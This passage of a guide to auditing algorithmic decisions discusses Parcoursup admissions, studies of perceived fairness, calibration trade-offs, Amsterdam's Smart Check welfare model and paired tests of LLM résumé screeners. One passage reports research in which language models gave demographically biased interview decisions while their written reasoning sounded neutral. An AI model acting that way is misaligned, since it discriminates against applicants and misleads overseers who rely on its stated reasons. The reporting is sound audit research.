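Tajouri and colleagues apply the four models to admissions in France. Until 2018, the national system often used lotteries to choose between equally good applicants for crowded subjects such as medicine and law. The highest administrative court ruled in December 2017 that the lotteries had no legal basis. The replacement, Parcoursup, matches school-leavers with courses across the country. Universities set their own criteria, and some select applicants by hand while others use local algorithms. A separate platform, Monmaster, handles applications for master's degrees.

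Unsuccessful applicants can appeal to a regional commission, which received about 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. They can also write to the university, where a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests a year and staff often send standard replies. If a proper answer took 20 minutes, 1,000 answers would take more than 330 hours.

Tajouri and colleagues think the official answers mostly don't address what applicants are asking. The ministry offers technical help with the platform, but applicants want to know which courses they should apply for. It points out that the system complies with the law, but applicants argue that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. It values efficient matching, while parents complain that the system is dehumanising. Applicants also want to discuss their case with somebody from the course, but rarely get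 the chance.

Some of the reasons that affected people receive may not be the real ones. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, which reports that regulations prohibit selecting master's students by grades. The director of one law programme nevertheless said that selection relied on grades in practice. The platform recorded a refused candidate's level as "satisfactory" and that of admitted candidates as "excellent", which doesn't explain how the programme chose.

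The figures on acceptance are harder to interpret. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called Parcoursup unfair, and in a 2023 poll, 83% of respondents found it stressful, which is a different complaint. Appeals come especially from strong students with highly educated parents, so they are poor evidence of who was treated worst. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that dialogue is the most promising remedy, although universities are short of staff. Their case study makes this plausible, but it doesn't compare applicants who had a discussion with applicants who got a standard letter.

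### What makes people rate a process as fair

In early experiments by the psychologist Allan Lind and others, people who could express their opinions during a process reacted more positively to its outcome than people who could not. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs cite these experiments without giving effect sizes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, in legal, medical and economic settings, people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they believe the process was fair.

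Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three features that organisations often add to automated decisions. They recruited people online and analysed answers from 267 of them. Each participant read about Kim, whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied four things:

- *explanation:* none, or the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval
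- *human oversight:* none, or an employee who checked the cases in which the algorithm was unsure
- *appeal:* none, a chance to object and add information, or a new decision by a different person
- *stakes:* a loan for a house or for a holiday

Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received (partial eta squared = 0.22), and appeals improved ratings of the procedure (0.14). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for, after setting aside the effects of the other features. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and neither feature's effect depended detectably on the stakes. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness better than ratings of the information did. A one-point rise in ratings of the procedure went with a 0.87-point rise in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for ratings of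 the information.

The appeal did less for Kim's sense of having a say than the main result suggests. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave these average ratings:

| | No appeal | Object and add information | New decision by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express her views | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All six ratings are negative. Most of the improvement came from one question, about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which participants could answer just by noticing that an appeal existed. In their written comments, 47 people wanted to be able to discuss the case with a human. This gives some support to Tajouri and colleagues' preference for dialogue, although nobody in the experiment took part in one. Participants were also judging a story about someone else's loan, which Yurrita and colleagues chose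 to limit the effect of people's own interests. People who have just been refused a loan themselves may well react differently.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, examined the human role more closely. They assigned 1,598 American online workers to four groups, and each group read about a different division of labour between an official and an algorithm. Every participant rated their group's arrangement from 1 to 7 in three settings: sending police to high-crime areas, admitting pupils to schools, and placing refugees in towns. No participant learned the outcome of any case.

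| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who always analyses the case and also consults the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who used the algorithm but also did a full analysis, partly because they expected more accurate decisions. Their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone had little to do with accuracy. But the differences were small. The largest, between the top and bottom rows, had an effect size $r$ of 0.155, equivalent to about 2% of the variation in ratings. All four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale.

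The two studies' findings on human oversight may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. In Yurrita and colleagues' study, an employee checked only uncertain cases. The closest match in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study is an official who usually relies on the algorithm, and this official scored only slightly better than the algorithm alone ($r = 0.044$, or about 0.2% of the variation). Yurrita and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects about 30 times that size, so they could have missed one this small.

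The middle rows of the table may matter most to an auditor. People rated an official who usually relies on the algorithm about as highly as one who decides without it, and the small difference could be chance. If employees in a benefits department approve nearly everything the software suggests, a survey might not reveal any loss of confidence, so the auditor would have to look at what the employees do.

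### Whether ratings follow actual fairness

People don't reliably notice unfair systems, which makes their ratings less useful to an auditor. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) tested this with people who dealt with a model repeatedly and could try to improve their qualifications. In one of the experiment's two versions, people who faced a fair model gave it an average fairness score of 19.4, while the two groups who faced an unfair model gave it averages of 18.8 and 17.3.

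The ratings differed in the expected direction, but individual answers varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 5. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person facing the fair model would give a higher score than a random person in the least satisfied group only about 61% of the time. The researchers didn't find this effect in the experiment's other version. Because answers vary so much, a large survey might detect a serious problem that a few interviews could easily miss.

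People may also disagree with an auditor about what counts as unfair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a hypothetical system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems:

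- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% for both
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or when they knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed in performance, participants tended to consider it fairer to keep the difference. This is surprising because the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could build it.

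Tong and colleagues conclude that people's judgments of a difference between groups depend on what they think caused it. Participants accepted a difference more readily if cancer seemed harder to detect in one group. The role of missing data is less clear because the paper's abstract reports that people accepted differences more readily when they matched an imbalance in the training data, while its introduction reports the opposite. The participants came from MIT mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, so they don't represent cancer patients.

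### When people accept an unfair result

An organisation could persuade people to accept an unfair process. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap between how fair people found automated and human decisions. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, explanations improved ratings even though the bank rejected the applicant, Kim, every time. Higher ratings are reasonable if the explanation is true, because a bank that explains a refusal treats the applicant better than one that doesn't. But a false explanation might raise ratings just as much, and Yurrita and colleagues warn that explanations can make a system seem fairer than it is.

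Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company claims it hires nearby people to support the local economy, but its real aim is to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Many applicants might accept the stated reason, and some might even admire it.

Tajouri and Tsoukiàs partly reply to this in the earlier paper. They treat compliance with rules and norms as necessary but not sufficient for a fair process, so if the company's address rule breaks discrimination law, the process is unfair however many applicants accept it. They also regard acceptance as provisional, because new information can overturn an argument. For example, an applicant who learns which neighbourhoods the software rejects can withdraw her agreement.

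The strength of this reply depends on the rules and on applicants' access to information. A bank may rely heavily on an applicant's district without breaking any written rule. Each applicant sees only her own letter, not the pattern across thousands of others, so she may never learn anything that would change her mind. People who have come to expect refusals may also ask for very little.

If everyone must agree that a process is fair, each person has a veto, and some losing applicants would reject any process. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs quote research showing that people discount fair procedures when they want to challenge a result. To prevent such vetoes, someone has to judge whether an objection is reasonable, which brings back the kind of outside standard that the subjective definition was meant to replace.

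In *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025), Suárez-Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas propose a dialogue in which a person chooses the characteristics that matter to her and challenges the decision, the data or even the fairness measure. The system replies with a justification. If she doesn't find it legitimate, she can ask a regulator for an audit, and if the dialogue exposes discrimination, she can seek redress. They haven't tested the dialogue with users, and it would mainly help people who complain. The bank's rural customers, who rarely appealed, would probably rarely use it either.

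An auditor can check whether explanations are true without waiting for complaints. She could take 100 refusal letters that give low income as the reason, raise each applicant's income in the data to the level stated in the letter, and run the software again. If 30 applicants are still refused, something important was missing from their letters. She could then tell a sample of applicants what she found, along with the results for each group, and ask again whether they accept the process. If acceptance falls sharply, many of them had accepted the process only because they didn't know these facts.

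### Running the survey

A claim about acceptance needs the same details as any other claim in the audit. The auditor should ask the people the organisation assessed, because online workers reading about Kim can't tell her what a particular bank's customers think. She should also record what respondents knew when they answered.

The timing of the survey matters because people who get what they want tend to rate a process more highly. Suppose 90% of successful applicants and 50% of unsuccessful ones call a process fair. An employer that accepts 40% of applicants will report 66% approval, and one that accepts 10% will report 54%, even though applicants with the same result rated the two processes identically. The auditor can avoid this by surveying applicants before they hear the result, or by reporting successful and unsuccessful applicants separately. Only a survey done after the result can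 cover the rejection letter and the appeal.

Fixed questions also limit what people can tell her. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, a participant who was asked how the lending site Kiva should order its loans compared the site to a market where vendors take turns at the best stalls. A rating from 1 to 7 wouldn't have produced that idea. She can hold a few open discussions before the survey to learn which questions to include.

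In the running hiring example, the employer also claims that at least 75% of applicants in each group consider the application process fair to them. Before the employer announces any decisions, the auditor surveys 200 random applicants from each group, and 150 in each group reply. Of those who reply, 120 (80%) in group A and 105 (70%) in group B call the process fair.

Among the people who replied, the claim holds for group A and fails for group B. But 50 people in each group didn't reply, and their views could change either result. Acceptance in the full sample could be from 60% to 85% in group A, and from 52.5% to 77.5% in group B. The auditor should try to reach more of the nonrespondents before giving a verdict.

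She also asks whether people knew that they could correct the form, and 60 respondents in each group did not. The employer's original claim about the process is still true, because everyone had the option. But many applicants were unaware of it, which the form's log couldn't show. The employer can fix this by mentioning the option in one sentence at the top of the form.

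## Checking the recommendation

An applicant can correct her form and approve of the process without learning what the software recommended about her. To check the recommendations, the auditor compares them across groups, regardless of what anyone decided afterwards. The auditor starts with what appeared on the user's screen, then looks for people the system left out and examines what it predicts, its scores, and the threshold that turns a score into advice.

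### What appeared on the screen

In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, software that gave each welfare application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 for staff to investigate, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a Dutch public record of the system, describes the output as one of two labels, meaning roughly "worth investigating" and "not worth investigating". If staff saw only the label, they could not tell a score of 0.57 from one of 0.95, and an auditor who compared average scores would be comparing information that staff never saw.

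Software can display the same recommendation in different colours for different applicants. Suppose a bank's software recommends approving 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and marks strong approvals in green and borderline ones in amber. The first group has 50 green cases and 10 amber, and the second has 20 green and 40 amber. The recommendation rates are equal, but if officers check amber files more strictly, the second group will face more of these stricter checks. The auditor should therefore keep a copy of the screen for each version of the software and compare the groups on every label and colour.

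Audits need to check ranking separately from scores and shortlisting. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) added signs of age, sex, disability and other characteristics to 100 invented candidates and ranked them for five jobs. Scores and places on the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of ranking quality each gave borderline results. One of the borderline results came from the neutral version, so not every movement in a ranking indicates bias.

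Some systems also write a summary of each candidate. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million such summaries from four large language models, changing only the name on each résumé. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence about how well the person suited the job varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. A recruiter could therefore read different praise for two candidates with the same score.

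The form of the answer also affects how well a model judges candidates. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two résumés, the order in which they appeared affected the choice. An audit of a model's scores therefore doesn't cover the yes-or-no answers an employer gets from the same model.

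### People the system never showed

A search tool makes an unseen recommendation about everyone it leaves out. At Barcelona's public employment agency, staff typed keywords and filters into a commercial platform, which returned some of the registered candidates. Galdón-Clavell found that nobody recorded who was missing from the results or why staff had chosen those keywords. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, and none involved anyone aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Staff could filter by age, but the records can't show whether they did or whether older people had never registered.

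These gaps can substantially change a selection-rate ratio. Suppose an agency has 500 registered candidates from each of two groups, all eligible for a vacancy. The search returns 200 from the first group and 100 from the second, and the software recommends half of each. Among the candidates returned, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1.00. Among all eligible candidates, the rates are 20% for the first group and 10% for the second, so the ratio is 0.50.

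To calculate the second figure, the auditor needs the filters and a list of everyone who was eligible at the time of each search. If the agency kept no such list, she can rerun some saved searches on an old copy of the database, or insert invented profiles and see which ones the search returns. Smart Check was simpler to audit in this respect because every welfare application went through it.

### What the system predicts

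A system can predict its target accurately and still give unfair advice if the target is a poor substitute for what people care about. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites research on an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, and this disparity did not show up in its overall performance figures.

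Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one lives far from a hospital and receives only $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the patient who lives far away as less needy. The auditor won't find this problem by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, because they match, so she has to compare the predictions with a better measure of illness.

Hiring systems often learn from records of what recruiters did. Zhao and Wei warn that these records mix up whether a candidate was qualified, whether the two sides were interested, and whether the recruiter saw the candidate at all. If recruiters rarely reached page two, the software may learn to treat people on page two as unsuitable.

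Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had labelled cases as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had labelled foreigners' cases as worth investigating too readily, a model that copied those labels would have looked accurate. The auditor can ask two people to relabel a sample of old files without seeing the names, and check whether their labels differ from the originals more often for one group.

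### From a score to advice

If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the people who score 0.80 should turn out to be qualified, and likewise for other scores. The auditor checks this for each group and each range of scores where she knows the outcomes.

An audit can miss problems with a system when a group is small. Roy and colleagues point out in *KAISEN* that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because it tested the wrong features, or because a group was too small, and that the report will look the same in all three cases. Even in a large group, there may be too few qualified people to measure the system's success rate for them precisely. If only 20 of 500 applicants in a group are qualified and the system recommends 16 of them, that rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

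The next step is the threshold. In the hiring example, the tool scores 2,000 applications from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for anyone who scores at least 60.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 150 | 90 |
| 60–79 | 150 | 190 |
| 40–59 | 300 | 320 |
| Below 40 | 400 | 400 |

The tool recommends 300 people in group A and 280 in group B, a ratio of 0.93. At a threshold of 80, it would recommend 150 and 90, a ratio of 0.60. At a threshold of 40, it would recommend 600 in each group. If the employer has fewer vacancies next year and raises the threshold to 80, the tool will fail the employer's 0.80 standard although nobody has changed the software. A recruiter who sorts by score and stops after 240 names will get the same 0.60 ratio this year.

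The auditor should calculate the ratio at every threshold the employer has used or expects to use, because the median score that New York's hiring law uses may be far from all of them.

The figure is 0.93, so the employer's claim about recommendations is true for January to June. Because the figure covers every applicant in that period, it has no sampling error as a description of what happened. It is less certain as a forecast for similar applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.81 to 1.07.

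The ratio doesn't support a claim about invitations or show that the advice was good. If 240 of the 300 people recommended in group A can do the job but only 140 of the 280 in group B can, then 80% of the recommendations were right for group A and 50% for group B, yet the ratio is still 0.93. The employer also can't conclude that the tool ignores group membership. The tool might favour group A for warehouse jobs and group B for office jobs, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

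### When calibration and equal error rates conflict

Two reasonable standards for a recommendation are that, in every group, a score should mean the same thing and the system should make mistakes at the same rate. A system generally can't meet both if the groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified (their base rates). Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and recommends everyone who gets 0.8.

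| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 |
| Scored 0.8 (recommended) | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified, among those who scored 0.8 | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Scored 0.2 (not recommended) | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified, among those who scored 0.2 | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Recommended, among the qualified | 80% | 50% |
| Recommended, among the unqualified | 20% | 6% |

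The tool is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses 20% of the qualified people in group A and 50% of those in group B. It also wrongly recommends 20% of the unqualified people in group A and 6% of those in group B.

To equalise the error rates, the employer could change the tool so that it recommends 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in group B as well. It would then recommend 256 of the 320 qualified people and 136 of the 680 unqualified people in that group. Of these 392 people, 65% would be qualified, compared with 80% of those recommended in group A, even though a recruiter would see the same recommendation for both groups.

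The algebra is short. Let $q$ be the share of a group that is qualified, $t$ the share of qualified people the tool recommends, $f$ the share of unqualified people it recommends, and $s$ the share of recommended people who are qualified. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups but $q$ differs, $s$ must also differ. The main exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the tool never makes a mistake. The conflict can arise without anyone being prejudiced, though a difference in base rates may come from past injustice or a badly chosen target.

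The choice between the standards depends on how people use the recommendation and which mistake does more harm. If a loan officer sees "80% likely to repay", calibration should probably come first, because she can't weigh the figure properly if it means something different for each group. If a hiring tool shows only "interview" or "do not interview", applicants have more reason to care how often it misses qualified people.

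*KAISEN* gives two hospital examples. In the first, staff use a score to decide which patients need extra support after going home. A missed patient may fall seriously ill, while a needless referral mostly wastes resources, so Roy and colleagues prioritize the rate of missed cases in each group. They also prioritize this rate for alarms that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but compare groups at a fixed alarm rate. Otherwise, a system could avoid missing anyone by sounding the alarm for every patient, and staff would soon ignore it.

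An auditor should report results against both standards but decide which one takes priority before seeing those results. Otherwise the organisation can choose whichever standard it passes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check. Its model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The software could not reject anyone. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided. But investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home, so a wrong flag could hurt someone even if they later received the benefit.

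Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harder on Dutch applicants, since a flag against one of them was more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. (Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so these cases were probably not typical.)

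The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

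The city then reweighted the training data, which means that it made some past cases count for more than others. Under the standard formula, the weight of a case is

$$\frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}.$$

Suppose 400 of 1,000 past cases concern non-Western nationals and 600 concern Western nationals, and staff labelled 250 in each group as worth investigating. A non-Western case with that label gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5/0.25, or 0.8, and a Western one gets 0.6 × 0.5/0.25, or 1.2. With all the weights applied, half of each group has the label. The model should then be less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western nationals as signs of risk. Amsterdam also lowered the weights of labelled non-Western cases and raised those of labelled Western ones.

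On the old applications, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. But the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew too.

Reweighting can also reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on simulated data in which every label was correct. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting raised that group's rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from this increase, and overall accuracy barely changed. In a hospital, this would leave more sick people without care. In a welfare office, an applicant whose case is missed avoids an investigation but may have to repay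 the money later.

Smart Check went live in 2023 and processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the original model had been biased against men. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation.

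The city gives a milder account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether a comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the old check.

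"Inconclusive" may fairly describe some of the results. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is about 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could easily miss a real bias or suggest one that wasn't there.

The threshold of 0.56 probably explains part of the poor performance. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, so that threshold was likely to flag too many ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

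The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers. Its earlier tests had found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. An auditor who examined only the software might have called the change a success because the biased model was gone.

The outside audit is also a useful example of how to work with confidential data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals also covered one characteristic at a time, so they could not have shown whether the model treated migrant women unfairly while seeming fair to migrants and to women. Hans de Zwart,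 an adviser to the city, had warned of this possibility.

### Paired applications

An auditor can test some recommendations without real applicants or known outcomes. She writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in the name, and submits both. Researchers have long tested employers this way, and now use the method on language models that screen résumés.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates each and asked whether to call each candidate, yes or no. Only the pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Seven favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and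 these results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general trend, but it shows that a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

The difference between groups can understate how often a name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.0 points, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs (15%). It favoured the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these and the white-sounding one in about 1,460, so most of the changes cancel out in a group comparison. Some models may react to any change of name, so the auditor should also swap names within the same group and see how often the answer changes.

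A model that shows little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instructed models not to discriminate and found little bias when the prompt was simple. When they added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning for these choices sounded neutral, so an auditor could not have found the bias by reading it. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering how the models represented race and gender internally.

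In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect of race or gender after correction. Being listed first moved a candidate up about 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. For jobs, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but they could not do so for loans or emergency patients.

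Vohra and Ravikiran also found that testing models with identical applications may reveal nothing. When the models ranked four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, they ranked them as tied every time and almost always recognised a fairness test. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models were suppressing a preference. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed the names among applications of different quality. They also planted known disparities to test their method, which recovered the large ones well but was unreliable for the smallest.

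The two papers used different models and prompts, so both could be right. An employer should test its own system with the real job description, instructions and answer format. A result for a general-purpose model with a one-line prompt is weak evidence of what the employer's recruiters will see.

Names are only one clue to a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details. Karvonen and Marks found bias when they replaced names with membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the choice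 of cue can change the conclusion. An auditor who tests only names therefore can't rule out bias triggered by other cues.

A paired test also misses disparities that come from real differences between applicants. The bank that deleted its group field and then relied on people's districts would pass a test of names, because its software doesn't use names. Its recommendations would still be as unequal as before. The auditor could change the district instead to see how much the software relies on it. The bank would then have to defend its use of district, because it could no longer say that the two applications were the same in every way that matters.

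## Checking how people use the recommendation

In the hiring example, the tool recommended interviews for 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 280 of the 1,000 in group B. To see how recruiters used this advice, the auditor matches each recommendation with the decision that followed.

### From recommendations to decisions

She needs three rates for each group. Let $R$ be the share of the group that the tool recommends. Let $F$ be the rate of following, meaning the share of recommended people whom recruiters invite. Let $E$ be the rate of adding, meaning the share of everyone else whom they invite anyway. The share of the group that gets an invitation is then

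$$RF + (1-R)E.$$

Suppose the employer's records show this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 300 | 280 |
| Invited, among those recommended | 240 (80%) | 168 (60%) |
| Not recommended | 700 | 720 |
| Invited, among those not recommended | 35 (5%) | 36 (5%) |
| Invited in total | 275 (27.5%) | 204 (20.4%) |

The ratio was 0.93 for recommendations but is 0.74 for invitations, so the employer's claim about decisions, which required at least 0.80, is false.

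A single override rate would have hidden the problem, because recruiters agreed with the tool in 1,757 of the 2,000 cases (88%). Separate override rates for each group would help a little, but they still combine rejections with additions, which have opposite effects. If recruiters reject 20 recommended people in one group and add 20 people in another, both groups have 20 overrides but end up 40 invitations further apart.

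The difference between the two rates of following is too large to put down to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 27 percentage points), but it might still have an innocent explanation. Half of the people the tool recommended in group A scored 80 or more, compared with about a third in group B, and recruiters may simply prefer stronger applications. To work out the most this could explain, the auditor can assume that recruiters invited all 150 of group A's top scorers and 90 (60%) of the other 150. At the same rates, they would have invited 204 (73%) of the 280 recommended people in group B. They actually invited 60%, so the split between these two score bands explains no more than 7 of the 20 points. She could learn more by comparing people with exactly the same score and reading the recruiters' reasons.

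### Dividing the gap between the tool and the recruiters

Group A's invitation rate is 7.1 percentage points higher than group B's. The auditor can find out how much of this gap comes from each stage by changing group B's figures to match group A's, one stage at a time.

If recruiters had followed recommendations for group B at group A's rate of 80%, they would have invited 26.0% of group B instead of 20.4%, so 5.6 points are attributed to the recruiters. If the tool had also recommended 30% of group B instead of 28%, recruiters would have invited 27.5%, so the remaining 1.5 points are attributed to the tool.

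The split changes if she starts with the tool. Recommending 30% of group B, while recruiters still follow 60% of the recommendations, raises the rate from 20.4% to 21.5%. The tool now accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and the recruiters for 6.0. The extra recommendations raise the rate less in this order because recruiters reject more of them. Neither order is more correct, so the auditor should report both, or the averages of 1.3 and 5.8 points. In either order, recruiters account for roughly four-fifths of the gap.

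In general, the first of these calculations is

$$\text{gap} = (R_A - R_B)(F_A - E_A) + R_B(F_A - F_B) + (1-R_B)(E_A - E_B).$$

The first term is the tool's contribution to the gap, and the other two are the recruiters'. The tool's contribution depends on $F_A - E_A$, which is how much more often recruiters invite applicants the tool recommended than other applicants. If they invited recommended and other applicants at the same rate, a biased tool would contribute nothing to the gap.

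This division is only arithmetic and doesn't show who made a mistake. If a smaller share of the tool's recommended candidates in group B could do the job, careful recruiters would reject more of them. The calculation would attribute the resulting gap to the recruiters, even though the tool had given worse advice about that group.

### When officials narrow the tool's gap

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that scores each child's risk to help them decide which reports about children the county should investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool-only figures match the shares of children the tool labelled high-risk.

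| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity. They did, in comparison with a fully automated system, but the county never used one. In comparison with what workers had done before, the gap hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence against letting this tool decide alone, but weak evidence that giving it to workers made their decisions fairer. (Other things may also have changed between the two periods, which is why some researchers run randomised trials of providing advice.)

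The rates of following and adding also can't be calculated from group totals like these, but the minimum rate at which workers rejected the tool's advice can. The tool labelled 67.9% of Black children high-risk, and workers investigated 50.2% of all Black children. So workers declined to investigate at least 17.7% of all Black children despite a high-risk label. For white children, the minimum is 6.9%.

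These figures are corrections. Shortly before Stapleton and colleagues published them, the county had sent new data and a better way to identify individual children and families with active cases. The first analysis also showed a larger gap for the tool alone (20 points) than for workers using it (9 points), so the main finding stayed the same, but two other results changed. In the first analysis, the share of children whom workers investigated rose by about 10 percentage points after the tool arrived, while in the second there was no noticeable change. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate, partly because the workers weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

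The correction also shows why an auditor should leave out cases where the official had no choice, such as those of families whose cases were already open. Otherwise she will count outcomes required by a rule as the official's decisions. The analysis still has a weakness, because it used scores that the county had recalculated to fix a glitch, and workers may have seen different scores for some children.

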